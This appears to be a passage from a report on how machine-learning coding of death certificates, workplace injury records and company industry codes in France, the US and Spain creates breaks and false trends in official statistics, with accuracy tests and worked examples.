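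If 60% of the deaths in a category already have codes, the network needs to be right on only 75% of the rest to meet a target of 90%. Where it fell short, people coded the certificates with the least certain predictions until the category reached the target. They then started a second round with a target of 92.5% but did not have time to finish it.

People coded about 18,350 certificates from 2018. Only 4,833 of these, less than 1% of the year's deaths, went to them because of a low confidence score. More than half of the 18,350 came from a research panel that includes 4% of the population, chosen by birthday. Another 3,272 were for deaths that need careful coding for public health reasons, such as those of mothers, children and people with HIV.

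A precision target also misses deaths that the network wrongly moves out of a small category. If it codes a homicide as an accident, the precision of the homicide category doesn't change, and that of the much larger accident category barely falls. In CépiDc's simulations, the results for homicide, tuberculosis and drug dependence were still poor. For these three causes only, people reviewed another 357 certificates from 2018, mostly ones for which a version of the network had suggested one of the three but the final code was something else.

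### Two measures of agreement

CépiDc had not coded all the 2018 and 2019 certificates by both methods, so it tested the new system on other years. It took random samples of the certificates from 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021 that people had coded, leaving out any used to train the network. It then added certificates coded by Iris in the right proportion, for a total of 797,651. For each certificate, it compared the original code with the one that the new system, with its referrals to people, would have produced.

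On the certificates that people had originally coded, the new system chose exactly the same underlying cause 84.1% of the time. These made up 41.6% of the test set. Iris had coded the others and would have coded them in the same way under either method, so they count as perfect matches:

> 100% − 41.6% × 15.9% = 93.4%

Zambetta and colleagues report 93.4% overall agreement. That figure depends as much on the share of certificates Iris codes as on the network. If Iris had coded 80% of French certificates, as it does in England, overall agreement with the same network would have been about 96.8%. At 93.4%, about one death in 15 has a different detailed cause from the one the old method would have given it. For the broad causes that the EU publishes, agreement was 95.6%, so about one death in 23 is in a different published category.

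Human coders and Iris make mistakes too, so a code can agree with the old method and still be wrong. But agreement is the right thing to measure for a trend, because the earlier years in the series contain the same mistakes.

The choice of test years is a weakness. People coded about 19,600 certificates from the birthday panel for 2018 and 2019, and CépiDc kept half of them out of the training data. Because people's birthdays have little to do with what they die of, these certificates are close to a random sample of those that Iris rejected. The half kept out of training would have been a direct test on 2018 and 2019, but the published evaluation does not use it.

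DREES (2023), the statistics department of the French health ministry, reported 93.0% agreement for the provisional figures, based on deaths in 2016 and 2017. Zambetta and colleagues got 91.4% with roughly the same approach on the wider set of years, leaving out COVID-19. Part of the difference may be drift, since the wider set includes deaths from 2020 and 2021.

### A 37% error in one category

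Zambetta and colleagues also compared the totals for each cause and advised readers how to treat the trends.

| Cause | Estimated error in the total | Advice on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Other external causes | −37% | Do not interpret it |
| Accidental poisoning | −8% | The fall from 2019 to 2020 was probably steeper |
| Blood diseases | −7% | The rise from 2017 to 2018 may have been larger |
| Dementia | +2% | The fall from 2019 to 2020 may have been smaller |
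| Accidental falls | +2% | The rise from 2019 to 2020 may have been larger |
| Other cancers | +2% | The apparent rise in 2018 and 2019 can't be interpreted |

"Other external causes" is a small leftover group for deaths that are not from disease and don't count as accidents, suicides, homicides or deaths of unknown intent. An error of −37% corresponds to a comparability ratio of 0.63, so the new system found at most 63% of the deaths in this group.

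The mistake distorts the trend twice because people coded the rejected certificates in 2017 and again in 2020. If the true number had stayed at 1,000, the published figure would have fallen to 630 in 2018 and 2019 and returned to 1,000 in 2020. The return would have looked like a 59% rise in the first year of the pandemic.

This happened despite 93% overall agreement because that figure averages over all deaths. If the group accounts for one death in 500, losing 37% of it lowers overall agreement by only 0.07 percentage points. The errors also mostly went in one direction. A network trained to give the most probable code tends to choose a common one when the text is vague, so rare causes lose deaths to common ones. Most of the table fits this pattern, and dementia and falls are among the causes that gained. For skin diseases, the network often chose the wrong code, but the errors cancelled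 and the total was about right.

Other cancers have a far smaller error, but Zambetta and colleagues declared their rise uninterpretable as well. Cancer death rates change slowly, so a 2% error can be as large as a real change over a year or two. For drug dependence, the researchers estimated an 8% undercount but said it would not affect the death rate, because so few people die of that cause.

The estimate of −37% may not apply exactly to 2018 and 2019. France introduced a new death certificate in 2018 that asks doctors whether a death looked like an accident, a suicide or a homicide, and forensic institutes began to send their data directly. Both changes affect the coding of external causes, and half of the test years came before the changes.

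France published warnings from the start. The notice Eurostat published with the provisional data separated the causes users could rely on from those to treat with caution. The tables of final figures mark each risky category with the likely direction of its error. But the warnings are in a technical note, and anyone who downloads the series from a database can easily miss them.

### Old mistakes and missing codes

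The 2017 figures for viral hepatitis were too high because of an error that CépiDc found later. The network was trained partly on certificates from that year, and Zambetta and colleagues think this is why the 2018 and 2019 hepatitis figures are also about 2% too high. Testing against past codes can't reveal errors that the network learned from those codes. Certificates from 2017 were in the test data too, so the network would have been scored as correct for repeating the error and wrong for avoiding it.

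The older network had the opposite problem. Its training data contained no COVID-19 codes, so it could never assign one. This did no harm for deaths in 2018 and 2019, but if CépiDc had used the network for 2020, it would have coded every COVID-19 death as something else, such as pneumonia. Iris would have rejected an unfamiliar word and passed the certificate to a person.

The year of death is part of the network's input, so identical certificates from different years can get different codes. This helps the network follow changes in the ICD's rules, but the network may also learn one year's coding habits and reproduce them. CépiDc could check for this by changing only the year on a batch of certificates and counting how many codes change.

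### Later years

CépiDc has routinely used the network for deaths from 2021 onward, but with far more help from people. CépiDc (2024) and CépiDc (2025) repeated the comparison with the old method for 2021 and 2022. Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025) did so for 2023 in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*.

| Year of death | Rules | Network | People | Agreement, all certificates | Agreement where people would have coded | Error in "other external causes" |
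|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | 62% | 34% | 3% | 93.4% | 84.1% | −37% |
| 2022 | 61% | 24% | 13% | 95.9% | 90.0% | −10% |
| 2023 | 62% | 21% | 15% | 96.6% | 91.6% | −6.3% |

For 2022 and 2023, the shares leave out the roughly 2% of deaths for which CépiDc received no certificate.

For 2023, CépiDc raised its precision target in stages to 97%. People coded about 41,000 certificates that the network had flagged and about 47,000 chosen at random. The random sample shows how the network performs on the current year's deaths, and CépiDc could in principle use it to correct the totals. CépiDc also keeps certificates that the network coded out of the training data, so that the network does not learn from its own mistakes. The data files record whether the rules, the network or a person coded each death, so researchers can check whether a sudden change is concentrated among the deaths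 that the network coded.

Better coding can create a false trend here too. If the true number of deaths from other external causes had been 1,000 in both 2022 and 2023, the published figure would have risen from 900 to 937, or 4%. For its rule-based coding, CépiDc (2026) decided to change the Iris dictionary only every three to five years, because annual changes were creating artificial movements in the figures. It still retrains the network for every year of deaths, and for 2023 it also dropped one of the two transformers. Its plans for 2026 include a formal approval process for new models and a way to return to the previous model if the new one is worse.

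The warnings may also miss a consistent bias in the network if it is small enough to pass for an ordinary fluctuation in deaths. CépiDc flags a cause when the difference between the old and new methods' totals is large compared with the chance variation in a count of deaths. In the test for 2023, the old method gave 17,958 deaths from diseases of the kidneys, urinary tract and genitals, and the new one gave 17,739. Chance variation in a total of that size is about 134, so a difference of 219 does not stand out. But both totals come from the same certificates, and only about 1,230 of these changed category, which gives the net change a standard error of about 35. The new method therefore almost certainly undercounts these deaths.

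### What a small error does to a forecast

The 2018 and 2019 figures also affect France's estimates of the pandemic's long-term effects. In *Grandes causes de mortalité et principales causes associées en France en 2024*, Fouillet, Aubineau and colleagues (2026) fitted a trend for each cause of death to the years 2015 to 2019, extended it to 2024 and compared it with the actual death rate. The network did much of the coding for the last two years of that baseline.

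Suppose the true death rate for some cause is constant but the network undercounts it by 2% in 2018 and 2019. The fitted line is then 0.8% too low in 2017, the middle year, and falls by 0.6% a year. By 2024 it is 5% too low, so a constant death rate looks 5% higher than expected. An undercount of 8%, as for accidental poisoning, would make the 2024 forecast about 20% too low.

Fouillet and colleagues also tried a baseline from 2012 to 2019, and they discuss only the results that hold for both baselines. The longer baseline reduces the 5% error to about 3%. The researchers found that deaths in 2024 from diseases of the kidneys, urinary tract and genitals were above their earlier trend. The network probably undercounted some of these diseases in 2018 and 2019, so part of the excess could come from the coding. If it still undercounted them in 2024, the two errors partly cancel.

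Fouillet and colleagues adjusted for two known breaks unrelated to the neural network. In 2019, France began coding unexplained cardiac arrest as an unknown cause instead of heart disease, and they applied the new rule to earlier years too. They also left out deaths coded as unspecified and of undetermined intent. Boulet and colleagues report that, among certificates on which the doctor had marked the intent as undetermined, the number given this code rose from 293 in 2020 to 2,100 in 2023. CépiDc had introduced a rule that assigns the code when the doctor marks the intent as undetermined and gives no cause beyond cardiac arrest.

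### The American system

The United States moved to machine learning in one step. NCHS's *MedCoder* explains that the new system went into use on 6 June 2022. NCHS finished coding the 2021 deaths with the old programs and used MedCoder for all deaths from 2022 onwards, so any break falls between 2021 and 2022. France changed its method in 2018, 2020 and 2021.

MedCoder also limits its model to coding the common conditions on the certificate. ACME, the rule-based program from the 1999 case, still picks the underlying cause. The coding of rare causes, where the French network did worst, should therefore depend less on the model. The new system could still cause a break because it codes many certificates that people used to code, and one wrong code can lead ACME to the wrong underlying cause.

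NCHS's description of MedCoder gives no comparability ratios between the old and new systems. NCHS could calculate them by running MedCoder on the 2021 certificates, which the old programs and human coders have already coded. Without these ratios, a false change between 2021 and 2022 would be hard to separate from a real one, because deaths from COVID-19 were changing quickly.

France hasn't published a full double coding of its 2018 and 2019 certificates either, and CépiDc's work plan for 2026 does not include one. Coudin and Robert say that one machine can code about 100,000 certificates a day, so in about four days the current network could recode the 2018 and 2019 certificates that the old one handled. This partial repair would still leave some errors in the figures, but probably much smaller ones.

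### ICD-11

France will soon have to change its classification as well. The World Health Organization's new revision, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022, but France has not set a date for using it to code deaths. CépiDc plans to have people code at least a sample of 2026 deaths under both revisions during 2027.

The current network can assign only ICD-10 codes, and there is no archive of millions of French certificates coded in ICD-11 to train a new one. CépiDc is building a table that matches the codes of the two revisions, which it could use to convert the old training data. But where one ICD-10 code corresponds to several ICD-11 codes, choosing the right one requires the doctor's text. A network trained on converted data would learn any mistakes in the table, as the current one learned the hepatitis error, and could not assign a new code that the table never produces.

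If France adopts ICD-11 and a new network in the same year, the published figures will combine two breaks. The certificates coded twice by people will show the effect of the new classification. To measure the effect of the new network, CépiDc would have to run it on the same certificates and compare its ICD-11 codes with the human coders' codes.

The sample size will limit what either comparison can show. CépiDc plans to compare the two revisions on deaths from the birthday panel, which includes about 25,000 deaths a year, so a cause responsible for one death in a thousand would appear only about 25 times a year. The American study of 1996 deaths was far larger because programs did nearly all of the coding.

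The certificates are also changing. Nurses throughout France have been able to certify deaths since April 2025. CépiDc expects to approve a new form in 2026, and it is working on a language tool that would ask doctors to clarify ambiguous entries as they type. Each change could alter the wording of certificates, so a ratio measured on 2026 deaths may not fit the certificates written when France switches.

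## US workplace injuries since 2014: a growing share coded by machine

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used a model to code some of its workplace injury records since 2014, and the share coded this way has changed almost every year. BLS publishes those shares, but it does not appear to have published how they affect the number of injuries in each category. France switched a third of its death certificates to neural network coding in one step, and CépiDc then estimated the error for each cause of death.

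The figures come from the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII), which requests injury records from about 230,000 workplaces a year. The federal safety regulator uses the results to help judge whether its enforcement works. For serious cases, employers answer a few short questions in their own words, which produces around 300,000 descriptions a year.

*Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by the BLS economist Alexander Measure, gives the example of a "sanitation worker" who slipped and fell on a wet gym floor while mopping it and fractured the right arm. The case is coded as janitor (occupation), fracture (nature of injury), arm (part of body), slipping fall (event) and floor (source). The job title alone could describe a refuse collector, so the coder has to notice the mopping. A sixth code records any secondary source, such as ice that caused a fall.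 Occupation codes come from the American SOC, and the other five from a separate injury classification, OIICS.

People coded every case until the 2014 survey. Measure (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing*, estimated that coding took about five minutes a case, or more than 20,000 hours a year. Coders chose among 840 occupations, 440 events and 1,400 sources.

### Sharing the records between people and a model

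BLS's first model, a logistic regression, learned from past records how strongly each word, pair of words or fragment of a word points to each code. For a new record, it adds up these weights and converts the sums into a probability for every code. In an example from Measure's 2013 talk, the job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% for three codes. The model assigns the likeliest code only if its probability passes a threshold, so it would code this record at a threshold of 60% but leave it to a person at 80%. People therefore code the hard cases, such as descriptions with rare words that did not appear in the past records. CépiDc uses a confidence score to divide death certificates between software and people in much the same way.

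BLS chooses the threshold by testing values from 0 to 100% on cases for which experts have settled the right codes. At each value, it combines the model's codes above the threshold with human codes below it. It then keeps the value that gives the best overall quality. This method is designed to get individual records right, not the totals.

The table shows the percentage of codes that the model assigned. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

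| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 14 | 25 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 46 | 46 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 59 | 74 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 73 | 71 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 66 | 50 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 81 | 84 |

BLS changed its coding model as well as the share of coding done by machine. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reports that BLS started switching to neural networks early in 2019. Employers report each year's injuries early in the following year, so the 2018 survey was probably the first coded with them. From the 2020 survey on, BLS used transformers, the same kind of network as in France.

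### How a change in the mix moves a total

Suppose people and the model each keep making exactly the same kinds of mistakes. A total can still move, because some records pass from one to the other:

> change in a category's count = records that pass from people to the model × (share the model puts in the category − share people would put there)

A hypothetical country has 100,000 workplace injuries every year, and its statistics office attributes 15,000 of them to floors in 2019. Between 2019 and 2020 the model's share of codes for the source of injury falls from 71% to 50%, as it did at BLS, so people take over 21,000 records. If the model would have coded 18% of these as "floor" and people code only 14% that way, the count drops by 840, or 5.6%. The next year the model's share rises to 94%, and it takes over 44,000 records from people. With the same four-point difference, the count rises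 by 1,760 to 15,920. Floor injuries appear to fall by 6% and then rise by 12%, although the injuries themselves have not changed.

The four points are invented, but the swings in the model's share are real, and the effect could occur even if the model and human coders were equally accurate. Moving a record from one to the other doesn't change the total if both would code it the same way. But most of the records that move are moderately difficult, and the two are more likely to disagree on those.

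### The falls in 2020 and 2023

BLS attributes the second fall to the survey's move in 2023 to the third version of OIICS, under which the model had few coded examples. According to its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the model assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022 but only 81% for 2023. BLS had expected a temporary decline. The shares support this explanation, because they fell for all five injury codes but rose from 83% to 89% for occupation, which uses a different classification. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until enough new examples existed.

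In 2020 the model's share fell for all six codes, and BLS does not give a reason in the same document. That year BLS introduced the transformers, and the pandemic affected the availability of both collection staff and employers. In private industry, 390,020 of the 1,176,340 cases that kept someone off work went into the leftover category "other diseases due to viruses", where BLS put COVID-19 because OIICS had no code for it. The last published figure for that category was 20 cases, for 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data*. BLS does not link any of these to the fall. An explanation based on COVID-19 would also have to account for why the share for occupation fell furthest, by 25 points, since a new disease doesn't change people's job titles.

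### Testing the models against people

Measure's 2013 talk described an early test that compared the model's codes with those BLS had already assigned. The model learned from 250,000 cases and then coded another 10,000. It matched the existing occupation code 80% of the time and the event code only 49% of the time. For comparison, BLS asked three people to recode 1,000 cases each. They matched the existing occupation code 66% of the time and the event code 47% of the time. The test couldn't show which codes were right, because the existing codes contained mistakes and the model had learned from codes made in the same way.

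A 2014 study by Measure compared a model with trained coders on cases for which experts had determined the best code. According to *Note to Reviewer*, a BLS memo (Kaplan 2015), the model was as accurate as the coders and sometimes more accurate. Human accuracy ranged from 54% to 82%, depending on the type of code.

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes a later test in more detail. BLS drew a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011 and hid their codes. Three experts in different regions coded each case without conferring, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. The models trained on about 1.3 million other cases from 2011 to 2015. The "manual process" in the table is the code each case originally received in 2011, after automated checks and two levels of review.

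| Code | Manual process (% correct) | Logistic regression (% correct) | Neural network (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Part of the body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | none | 85.0 |

Averaged over the codes, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process and 24% fewer than the logistic regression. The logistic regression also beat the manual process on average, but for the broader categories that many users prefer, it was slightly worse on events (81.4% against 82.1%) and sources (77.1% against 78.7%). BLS was using the logistic regression at the time, though only for its most confident predictions.

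These results are impressive for individual records, but 1,000 cases are too few to check most totals. A category with a tenth of all injuries has about 100 cases in the sample, so a false jump of 10% could be mistaken for chance variation. Most of the 840 occupations would appear once or not at all. The sample also comes from the same period as the training data, so it can't reveal drift.

### Disagreement between experts

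Some descriptions have no obviously correct code. Measure gives the example of an employer who lists a worker's job as "firefighter/paramedic", when the classification has separate codes for the two. When the regional experts coded the 1,000 cases, pairs of them chose the same code only 70.4% of the time on average.

The 70.4% agreement rate limits how accurate the experts can be. If each is right on a share *p* of the codes and they make mistakes independently, two of them agree at least *p*² of the time, so *p* can be at most the square root of 0.704, or 84%. The neural network scored 82% on average over the six codes and 79% on occupation. It was more accurate than the routine human process, which averaged 71%, but a careful expert working alone may be about as good as the network. These scores also depend on the national office's rulings on cases where experts had disagreed, and another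 panel might have ruled differently.

Inconsistent human coders can distort a trend less than a consistent model does. Suppose 1,000 injured workers have the job title "firefighter/paramedic", and 600 are mainly firefighters and 400 mainly paramedics. If human coders guess in those proportions, they code about 52% of the records correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and both totals are correct. The model gives "firefighter" a probability of 60% every time, so if the threshold for automatic coding is below 60%, it codes all 1,000 as firefighters. It gets 60% right, more than the human coders, but counts all 400 paramedics as firefighters. BLS could avoid this by counting each such record as 0.6 of a firefighter and 0.4 of a paramedic, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

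People may also code differently once they can see the model's answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) instructs its staff to review and validate every code the model assigns, according to the survey's official handbook, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. Kaplan worried that people might accept suggestions uncritically and planned an experiment with 1,260 online workers, in which some would see suggested codes before choosing, some afterwards and some not at all. BLS had too few coders for such a study and feared that a bad first impression would put them off later versions. If reviewers defer to the model, its mistakes go uncorrected and can enter the next round of training. The 1.3 million cases from 2011 to 2015 already included some codes that the model had assigned and people had reviewed.

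### What BLS has published about trends

BLS publishes the model's share of the coding for each code and year, the accuracy tests, and the program behind the neural network. Its handbook explains when and why automatic coding began. Readers can see that the method changed, but not how much the change affected any category.

The official lists of breaks in the injury series leave out automatic coding. The timeline in the 2020 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook marks breaks in 2002, 2003, 2011 and 2014, all due to new record-keeping rules or classifications. The Bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, from 2023, adds the new injury classification. An analyst who relies on these notes would treat the figures on the nature of injuries from 2011 to 2019 as one series, even though the model's share of the coding rose from zero to 94% during those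 years. The net effect may well be small for most categories, but the analyst would not know from the notes to check for a false trend.

BLS could estimate the effect from records it already has. People coded every case from 2011 to 2013 under the same injury classification that applied until 2022. That is about 780,000 records if the 1.3 million cases were spread evenly over the five years. BLS could train a model on four fifths of them, use it to code the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth held out each time until every record had a machine code. Comparing the two sets of codes would give a comparability ratio for each category, and applying each year's threshold would show how the effect grew. This estimate would be far more precise than one from a test on 1,000 cases, and BLS would pay only for computer time.

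BLS now publishes the detailed figures for two years at a time. It released those for 2023 and 2024 in January 2026 and plans to release those for 2025 and 2026 in 2027 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The model assigned 81% of codes for 2023 and had averaged 84% partway through the 2024 collection. BLS expects the model's performance to return to previous levels over the coming years. If its share returns to 92% for 2025 and 2026, nearly one code in ten will have passed from people to the model between the two releases. In the floor example, that shift alone would raise the count by about 2.5%.

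## Industry codes in France: retraining, a new classification and language models

France's statistical office, Insee, uses a machine-learning model to assign industry codes to new companies. As in the US injury survey, the model codes the clearer records and people code the rest. Insee retrains the model regularly, and in January 2027 it will replace its list of industries. To prepare, it has used language models to recode about a million old records.

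### From a description to an industry code

People who set up a company in France describe its business in their own words. Insee then enters the company in Sirene, the national business register, with one of 732 industry codes. The list is the French version of NACE, the European Union's classification of industries. Until November 2022, a program called Sicore compared the descriptions with a file of coded examples and left unmatched descriptions to clerks. Its replacement used fastText, an open-source text classifier from Facebook's research lab.

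As Faria, Randriamanana and Seimandi explain in *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model*, the model converts each word, short phrase and fragment of a word into a list of numbers. It averages these lists and uses the average to calculate a probability for every code. The fragments help with misspelled words. But averaging loses most of the word order, so the model can't identify the main activity in a description like "mainly plumbing but also roofing".

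The confidence score is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the model gives one code 70% and the next 10%, the gap of 60 points probably passes the threshold, and the company gets the first code automatically. If the top two codes get 40% and 35%, a clerk chooses the code, with the five most likely ones shown on the screen.

### Drift and how Insee watches for it

Insee trained its first model on about 10 million registrations from 2014 to 2022. The model scored 89% on records from the old system but only 80% on a small hand-coded set from the new one. The main cause was a new form on the single online portal that companies have had to register through since January 2023. Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026) contrasts a typical old description, "BAKERY", with a long, misspelled one from the portal about vacuuming and mopping offices. The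 share of descriptions that Insee could code automatically fell to 30%, which overwhelmed its clerks. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the test set, because only certain types of companies used the new system at first.

Slower drift comes from changes in businesses themselves. When companies first rented out electric scooters, for example, a model trained on earlier registrations might have grouped them with scooter repair shops. Faria and colleagues expect new kinds of business to get low confidence scores and so be sent to a clerk. That is reasonable, but a model can also be confidently wrong about kinds it has never seen.

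Insee rebuilds a dashboard every night from the model's logs. Staff can choose two periods and compare how the model distributed companies across industries in each. A shift could mean drift or a real boom in an industry. The dashboard also shows the average length of the descriptions and the most common words, which helps staff tell drift from a boom, since a boom in cleaning companies would not make other companies' descriptions longer.

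Staff regularly hand-code a batch of recent registrations to measure accuracy directly, which takes about a minute per record. The first five batches contained about 8,400 records. That is enough to estimate overall accuracy every month, but it averages only 11 records per industry code. Only one person codes each record, so the test data also include that person's mistakes.

### What retraining repairs and what it moves

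Faria and colleagues propose retraining every three to six months, and sooner if accuracy falls below a set level or many similar companies successfully dispute their codes. Retraining restores accuracy because the latest registrations include the codes clerks assigned to new kinds of business. Insee can also correct old records before it retrains, for instance when an activity has moved to a different code.

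The researchers compared models trained on the new registrations plus different amounts of older data. Older data adds examples, but some of them carry outdated codes. The amount of older data made almost no difference, as every model was right 77% to 78% of the time, and the researchers suggest keeping three to five years of data. They could not test updating the existing model with new records alone, which would take less computing, because fastText makes that difficult.

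They also tried CamemBERT, a larger French language model, which was right 76% of the time against 75% for fastText. This gain was too small to justify a switch. Both models were right on 71% of the records and gave the same wrong code on 17%, but they gave different codes on the other 12% or so. A switch would therefore have changed the model's code for about one company in eight, which matters for trends even though accuracy would have risen by only one point. Clerks would have settled some of these cases, and two versions of the same model presumably disagree less, but their accuracy scores would not show how much.

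European statistical offices recommend better checks in a guide from AIML4OS, their joint project on machine learning. An office should compare each retrained model with the current one before switching, and look at every category as well as the overall accuracy. Germany's office relies mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of companies placed in an industry that belong there) with sensitivity. But two models with the same F1 score can give very different totals, because the expected count is:

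> count = true number × sensitivity / precision

Suppose there are 1,000 cleaning companies, and the current model has a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 80%, so it counts 1,125. A retrained model with a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 90% has the same F1 score but counts 889, which is 21% fewer. A change this large is unlikely, but the count still falls by more than 2% if sensitivity drops from 85% to 84% and precision rises from 85% to 86%.

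Small breaks like that also add up, though each is too small to notice. If each retraining moves an industry's count by about 2% in a random direction, ten retrainings over five years will typically move it by about 6%.

In a register, one retraining can also create a long false trend. The new model codes new companies, while most existing ones keep their codes. Suppose the new model puts 10% more companies in an industry than the old one did, and a tenth of the industry's companies close and are replaced each year. The number of new companies jumps at once, but the total grows by 1% in the first year and slightly less in each later year until it is 10% too high.

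Insee can measure each of these breaks by coding a few months of registrations with both the old and new models. This requires keeping every old model in working order, which AIML4OS already recommends.

### A million old records and three language models

The EU's new classification, NACE Rev. 2.1, is the first revision in more than 15 years. The French version becomes official on 1 January 2027, when every active company in Sirene gets a new code, according to a government answer published by France's National Assembly.

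Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) counts 746 codes on the new list. Of the 732 old codes, 551 have a single successor, so a table can convert them. The other 181 have several possible successors, usually two, though two of the codes have 38 each. These 181 codes are a quarter of the old list but cover 52% (about 1.4 million) of the 2.7 million records from the new register that Insee uses for training. Coding those 1.4 million records by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 23,000 hours.

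Insee used language models for this recoding, as its *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) describes. For a health practice whose old code has several successors, the program looks up the new codes, such as physiotherapy, alternative medicine and other health activities. It sends the model the company's description, the old code and the official notes on each candidate. For example, the physiotherapy note excludes osteopaths. The model returns one candidate or reports that the description is too vague.

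About 25 experts hand-coded some 30,000 of the ambiguous records as a benchmark. Insee tested three versions of the method, one of which had Qwen reason at length before answering.

| Model | Matches the experts' code | Matches when the experts' code was among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 75.7% | 84.1% |
| Gemma | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Majority vote of the three | 78.3% | 86.9% |

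The experts often disagreed with each other too. When three of them coded the same records separately, all three agreed on 62% of the records and at least two agreed on 96%. Two experts picked at random would therefore agree about 73% of the time, so the majority vote matched the benchmark about as closely as one expert matches another.

For about 10% of the records, the experts' code was not among the candidates, mostly because the old code was wrong. Insee tried to avoid inheriting these errors by having a search program pick candidates from the whole new list. Accuracy fell to 65%, because the search left out the right code more often than the method based on old codes did. The inherited errors do less harm to a trend, since the old series contains them too.

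The models also gave confidence ratings, but they were overconfident on right and wrong answers alike. Insee therefore couldn't use these ratings to decide which records to send to people, although it does use the gap between probabilities for this.

Insee trained a new classifier on about a million records recoded by the language models and 1.3 million converted by table. It was right about 80% of the time on the new list, as the old classifier had been on the old one. About 400,000 ambiguous records are missing from the training data, probably because their descriptions were too vague. If so, the classifier was trained on fewer of the descriptions that are hardest to code.

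### Companies without a description

The register has more than 10 million active entries, and Insee has deleted many old descriptions for privacy reasons. Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2024) estimated that about 70% of the entries with ambiguous codes still had a description. Insee planned to use survey answers and other agencies' files for the rest where possible. Small businesses with neither could be given the new code that most often replaces their old one.

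That default could create a false trend lasting years. Suppose 10,000 small businesses share an old code. Of these, 7,000 belong in new industry A and 3,000 in new industry B, but the default puts all 10,000 in A. As businesses close and new ones register with descriptions, B appears to grow from nothing and A appears to shrink. The same error would occur if the US injury model coded every "firefighter/paramedic" as a firefighter.

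If Insee assigned 30% of these businesses to B at random, the totals would be right, but many businesses would get the wrong code by chance. Insee expects disputes over codes because a code can affect which collective labour agreement applies. Companies have been able to look up their future code and request a review since January 2026, according to Entreprendre Service Public's *Check out your future APE code now!* (2026). This should correct some of the default codes, though small businesses have little reason to check theirs.

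### Coding one sample four ways

In 2027 France will change both its list of industries and the model that assigns them. *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census* (Malherbe, Coudin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar change in the French census, which introduced a new list of occupations together with machine-learning models. An ordinary comparability ratio would combine the effects of the new list and the new model.

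Insee has arranged for new companies to get a code on both the old and new lists during the transition. Under its 2024 plan, however, clerks would check difficult cases only on whichever list was official at the time, and codes on the other list would be assigned fully automatically. A difference between a company's two codes could therefore come from the change of list or from the lack of a clerk's check.

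The remedy is to code one sample of records in all four combinations. Suppose these are the results for one industry's share of companies:

| | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| Old list | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| New list | 9.2% | 10.1% |

Changing only the list lowers the share by 0.8 points, and changing only the coder raises it by 0.6. If these effects simply added up, changing both would lower the share by 0.2 points, to 9.8%, but the actual figure is 10.1%. The remaining 0.3 points are the interaction, which appears only when both change. It can arise if, for example, the new coder has trouble with a category that the new list created.

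Joining the two series requires only the two corners, 10.0% and 10.1%, which give a ratio of 1.01. But this ratio combines a change in definition and a change in coding errors that almost cancel. The next retraining will change the coder again but not the list, so the errors could shift by half a point or more with no change in definition to offset the shift.

It is hard to apply the new list with the old coder, because a model trained on old codes can't return new ones. An office can approximate this by taking the code the old coder assigned, even when it is wrong, and having experts choose among the new codes that replaced it.

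The sample also has to be fairly large. If the two coders disagree on 2% of records about whether they belong in the industry, the coder effect has a standard error of about 0.14 points in a sample of 10,000. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, so its standard error could reach 0.2 points, and an interaction of 0.3 points might then be due to chance.

The effects have to be estimated for each industry or occupation, because a new coder does not affect them equally. ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* compared a learned model with the British office's rule-based tool on answers from a coronavirus survey. The model assigned the right code to 76% of people, compared with 46% for the rules. But it coded only 52% of bookkeepers and payroll staff correctly, compared with 70% for the rules. In practice,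 clerks would code many of the answers that the rules missed, so published figures would differ by less.

Spain already gives users part of the table. It has published its labour force survey results under both the old and new industry classifications since the first quarter of 2026, according to Banco de España's *Incorporation of CNAE 2025 into the Economically Active Population Survey*.

### Trials in Spain, Zambia and Britain

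Spain had no records coded to its version of the new classification, which has 664 classes. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* describes how the Spanish statistical office collected training data for its coding tool, CodIA. The office added a question to two large business surveys and surveyed another 110,000 businesses whose old code corresponded to several new ones. A fastText model trained on the resulting 420,000 or so examples correctly coded 63% of about 1,000 expert-checked descriptions.

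The developers then added the official notes, along with synonyms and whole descriptions written by language models, bringing the total to 2.5 million examples. Accuracy rose to 69%. Adding difficult queries that users had emailed to the office produced a larger gain, from 41% to 53%. The model was still less accurate on rare classes than on common ones. Invented examples can also create a break in the series, because they change how often each class appears in the training data, and therefore how often the model assigns it.

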